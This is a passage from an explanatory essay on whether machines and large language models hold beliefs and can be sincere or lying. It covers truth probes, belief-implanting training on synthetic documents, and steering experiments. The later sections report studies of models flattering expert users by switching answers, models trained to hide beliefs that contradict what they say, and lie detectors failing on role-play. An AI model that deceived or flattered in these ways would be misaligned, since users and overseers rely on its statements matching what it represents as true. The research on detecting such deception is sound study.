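| Ingredient | Who chooses it | Could the machine refute it? | Verdict on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | the writer of the specification, and the analyst who decides which part to assume | sometimes, if it can detect a fault | honest error, if A is "the sensor works" |
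| Ordering | the modeller, or a programmer who stores one | no, a surprising reading is compatible with it | honest error if only faults are surprising; no belief if closed doors are equally surprising; contrary to belief if they are more so |
| Prior | the modeller, guided by data on whichever doors seem relevant | partly, but not from readings alone | assertion without belief, since the degree of belief is about 0.33 |
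| Translation | the designer of the machine's language, or the analyst who reads its memory | no, its stored values have no meaning without one | honest error if the record means "the door is closed"; assertion without belief if it means "the sensor reads closed" |
| Function | the history of the sensor's design or selection, and the theorist who decides how to describe it | no, its memory does not contain that history | honest error, if the function is to indicate a closed door |

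In every row, the machine has the same memory and sensor and makes the same false statement, but the statement is an honest error on some accounts and an assertion without belief on others.

Sometimes a machine's states do not determine a degree of belief. Zamir and Moses consider a version of their firing example in which nobody assigns a probability to whether Alice's signal is on. If Bob then receives no message, he has no degree of belief about whether Alice is firing. Similarly, if nobody assigns a probability to the door being closed, we cannot use a probabilistic account to determine whether the machine's statement is sincere.

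A proof that a machine is sincere therefore depends on an account of belief and a particular choice of its ingredient. In the second building, an engineer who assumes that the door machine's sensor works could prove that the machine believes everything it prints. Another engineer, using the building's statistics, could prove that it believes none of it. Both proofs would be correct, but someone told only that the machine is "sincere" or "insincere" would not know which account and ingredient the proof used.

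The accounts sometimes agree. In the first building, where half of the doors are closed, the machine's statement in *r*₄ is an honest error on all five accounts, as long as we take the record to be about the door and count only faults as surprising. The accounts agree even more widely about the deceptive machine, which prints "the door is closed" when its reading is "open". In the second building, its degree of belief in what it prints is about 0.0002, so the statistics that cast doubt on the honest machine strengthen the case against the deceptive one. On all five accounts, the deceptive machine believes that the door is open, again provided that its record is about the door, and it is lying in both buildings, which is easier to establish than that the honest machine is sincere.

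## Evidence from trained neural networks

Deciding whether the door machine was lying or mistaken depended on facts its makers could supply, such as a data sheet for the sensor or a declared list of beliefs. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, come with neither. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Training has the model predict the next word in passages of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly. No programmer declares a belief store, specifies normal operation or chooses a prior. Of the five ingredients, the model comes with only a history of selection, and it is unclear what that history selected for.

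A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation vector. It recalculates these vectors in a series of layers and uses the last token's final vector to give every possible next token a probability. Anyone with the model's weights can read or change the vectors at any layer, but it is hard to tell whether a vector that correlates with the truth is also a belief.

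### Four standards for belief

We can learn about people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They set four standards for such a state, which it can meet to varying degrees. The table gives approximate formal counterparts of these standards.

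| Standard | What it requires | Closest formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | Dretske's indication, a correlation between state and world |
| Coherence | The marks fit together across negation, conjunction and rephrasing | closure and consistency for yes-or-no beliefs, the probability axioms for degrees of belief |
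| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for different subjects | Alechina and Logan's fixed translation from states to sentences |
| Use | The model relies on the marks, as beliefs, in producing its output | accounts that define belief by behaviour |

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on the philosophy of interpretation to defend accuracy as a standard for belief, even though beliefs can be false. To understand a speaker of an unknown language, we must first assume that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. We can identify the speaker's mistakes only after making that assumption.

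No single standard is enough. "True and easy to verify online" would match "true" on almost any test set, and "true in some other possible world" is coherent. Both properties resemble the alternative arrows for the door machine, which also met every formal condition.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that receives an activation vector but not the sentence that produced it. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

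1. Collect statements and label each as true or false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activation vector *h* for its final token at a chosen layer.
3. Find a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Test the result on statements that played no part in step 3.

If the probe works, researchers call *w* a truth direction. They often report the probe's performance as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

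Azaria and Mitchell's early probes classified statements with high accuracy, and Burns and colleagues found candidate truth directions without labels by searching for coherent answers. But in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that neither method handled negation well. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. A probe would fail in this way if it had learned only which words tend to appear together.

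In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem was in the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations.

| Model | Topics on which the probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
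| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

A control also tested whether the probes were creating the pattern themselves. On one topic, AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, but all were 1.0 with its trained weights. Probes trained on simple statements also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics.

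The improvement with more capable models is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak standard for belief. Their tests also address closure under consequence only indirectly, because they compare a probe's outputs with the facts and not with one another. A model that believes that penguins can fly and that Paris is in France should also believe the conjunction. If a probe reported all three beliefs, its outputs would be coherent, but this kind of test would count two of them as errors.

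Degrees of belief are even harder to test for coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact conditions under which a model's probabilities for a pair of statements are coherent, but notes that passing this test for separate pairs does not show that a single distribution fits all of them. Suppose a model gives *A*, *B* and *C* a probability of 1/2 each and, for every pair, gives a probability of 1 to the claim that exactly one of the two is true. Each pair is coherent, but the three claims cannot all be true.

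### Implanting a false belief

If a model's beliefs are mostly true, a record of what it believes is hard to distinguish from a record of what is true. One solution is to give the model a false belief on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

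They then looked for effects that went well beyond repeating the claim. For instance, they asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their training had included something false, and they used a second model to argue against the claim over four turns.

Both the prompt and the synthetic documents changed how the model did related tasks, but under pressure the model often abandoned the prompted beliefs and kept most of the trained ones. Direct edits did poorly throughout. Probes indicated that the model often represented the claims from the documents much as it represented true statements. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. These claims were fragile and left distinctive traces in the activations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the methods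 by training models on documents with the relevant fact in the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned the beliefs after repeated objections.

A model can learn the wrong baking temperature from documents, rely on it in other tasks and defend it when challenged. Such a model closely parallels the door machine in *r*₄. It also fits McCarthy's conditions well, since its beliefs have obvious consequences and it acts on them. This is some of the best evidence for fallible belief in a trained network, at least on a behavioural account.

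One case fits KD45 badly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. If we say the model held both beliefs at once, its beliefs violate KD45's consistency axiom. We could instead say that its beliefs vary with the task, but then a single belief relation would misdescribe the model.

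### Flattery, role-play and hidden beliefs

Sincerity depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, so a useful probe has to work when the two differ. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes do this in Llama-3.3-70B. They first trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is good evidence of uniformity.

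The researchers then tested flattery. They asked the model questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly detect these lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the data, including flattery, did well on everything. A single translation from activations to truth values therefore exists for these cases, but the researchers could not find it from ordinary statements alone.

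The result depends on taking the model's first answer as its belief. The model's belief may instead have changed, because the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematical claim. On a probabilistic account, the user's note is part of the local state, so a switch could be sincere.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a different standard of belief. He trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Two kinds of activation probe did much better on models that had only been prompted to lie than on these 13. Another language model that read the reasoning was 82 per cent accurate, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support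 high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Role-play also raises the question of whether a probe should detect the model's beliefs or the character's. A model playing a conspiracy theorist, for example, may assert a falsehood that the character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models in such roles and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes did not reliably flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

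These failures are a bigger problem for the account of belief as stored content than for the other accounts. Reading a belief base requires a dictionary that stays the same from state to state, and the dictionaries researchers have learned so far often stop working when the model flatters someone or plays a part. The models may still have beliefs in these situations, since the probes may be reading the wrong part of the network.

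### Changing the state

A probe can read information from a network's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a clear success with a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers found activations that encoded the colour of the piece on each square. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square.

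Interventions on truth directions have had weaker effects. Ying and colleagues separated a general truth direction from directions specific to one kind of statement, then shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong one. The specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction best met the standard of uniformity but did worse on the standard of use. The comparison may be unfair to the general direction, because it also reflected flattery and the questions were all factual.

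Context can even reverse an intervention's effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the same push had opposite effects on a model's answers about chakras depending on whether the questions came alone or after a long conversation about them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how undecided a model was between actions, with a correlation of 0.77, but no targeted intervention on the same activations reliably controlled what the model did. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the activations are irrelevant, because it tested only some layers and directions.

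The effect was much larger when models decided whether to answer at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then repeated them with a fifth option, to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer in the first round, rescaled to match how often the model was right. GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

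This resembles defining belief as probability above a threshold, except that the threshold comes from the model's behaviour rather than from whoever describes the model. However, the threshold may not be a fixed feature of the model, because the instructions recommended caution.

Kumaran and colleagues then altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. They subtracted the average activation vector of the second group from that of the first. Adding this difference to the activations for new questions should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions with the strongest subtraction, 28.2 per cent with no change, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest addition.

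This shows that the activations affect the decision, but it is less clear that they represent confidence. The vector came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a tendency to answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But the model picks the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as the decision. A vector built from confidence in the first round, when the model could not abstain, would be a better test.

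### Internal and stated confidence

Models can also report their confidence in words. In the four models Kumaran and colleagues studied, this stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence calculated from output probabilities. Each measure helped predict whether a model would abstain, even when the other was known. These models seem to have at least two partly independent signals that affect whether they abstain, whereas the probabilistic account gives an agent a single degree of belief in each fact.

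A model's stated confidence is usually less informative than its internal signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence lie at right angles to each other. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes distinguished right from wrong answers better than the models' own statements did, raising the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning. The probes also nearly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

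These probes fit Zamir and Moses's definition of degree of belief fairly well. A probe that predicts whether an answer is right estimates the probability of a fact given part of the model's local state, whether or not the model uses that probability. The researchers set the prior by choosing the questions, so a probe that is well calibrated on one set of questions may be overconfident on a harder set, just as a "closed" reading was less reliable in the building with few closed doors.

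### Whether language models have beliefs or credences

Philosophers use "credence" for a degree of belief that is a real mental state and helps explain what an agent does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences.

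The best argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that these would explain what models can do. For example, credences about where things are would explain how a model can move through a simulated space using typed commands and then describe the layout. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. They add that probes show only that a model has information about truth. A probe could decode a model's desires just as well if their strength happened to correlate with the truth.

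Even if credences exist, the usual measurements may miss them. Suppose we want a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. We could ask it for a percentage, but a single reply is unreliable because the model's output is partly random. We could ask 100 times who directed the film and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting called temperature. Models calculate a score *x* for each token and give the token a probability proportional to e^(*x*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 would change the probabilities of two answers from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1.

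Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of *T* = 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice. But Kumaran and colleagues had to use a temperature of 4.1 to make GPT-4o's probabilities match its accuracy. With two possible answers, this turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.75. The activations don't determine which figure is the credence, so the observer again has to choose, this time by setting the temperature.

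Output probabilities also differ from credences in that they apply to tokens rather than propositions. We could estimate a credence by adding up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", but it is unclear how to count "probably". And the total may change if we rephrase the question without changing its meaning.

Chalmers is more optimistic, partly because his criteria are less demanding. He argues that we need something like beliefs and goals to explain AI systems. If we find only the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a model's activations, we can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it treats a proposition as a goal or as a fact. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat could have. A model whose answers change with the wording may be in an intermediate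 state, as people sometimes are, and lack a definite belief. That description would fit the model that both used and rejected the inverse cube law.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model may need to track facts about the world in order to predict text about it. They are answering sceptics who object that language models do not aim at truth, and they quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model knows nothing because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

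The objection is harder to answer on a teleosemantic account, where content depends on what past selection favoured. Training kept whatever improved prediction, so the function of an apparent truth signal might be to indicate what people are likely to write. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track likelihood instead of belief. But it also reports that the direction separating falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Models therefore seem to represent what people once believed separately from what is true, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry.

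Chalmers adds that later training rewards true answers, which could give an internal state the function of indicating truth. But human raters can reward only what seems true to them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this stage of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.
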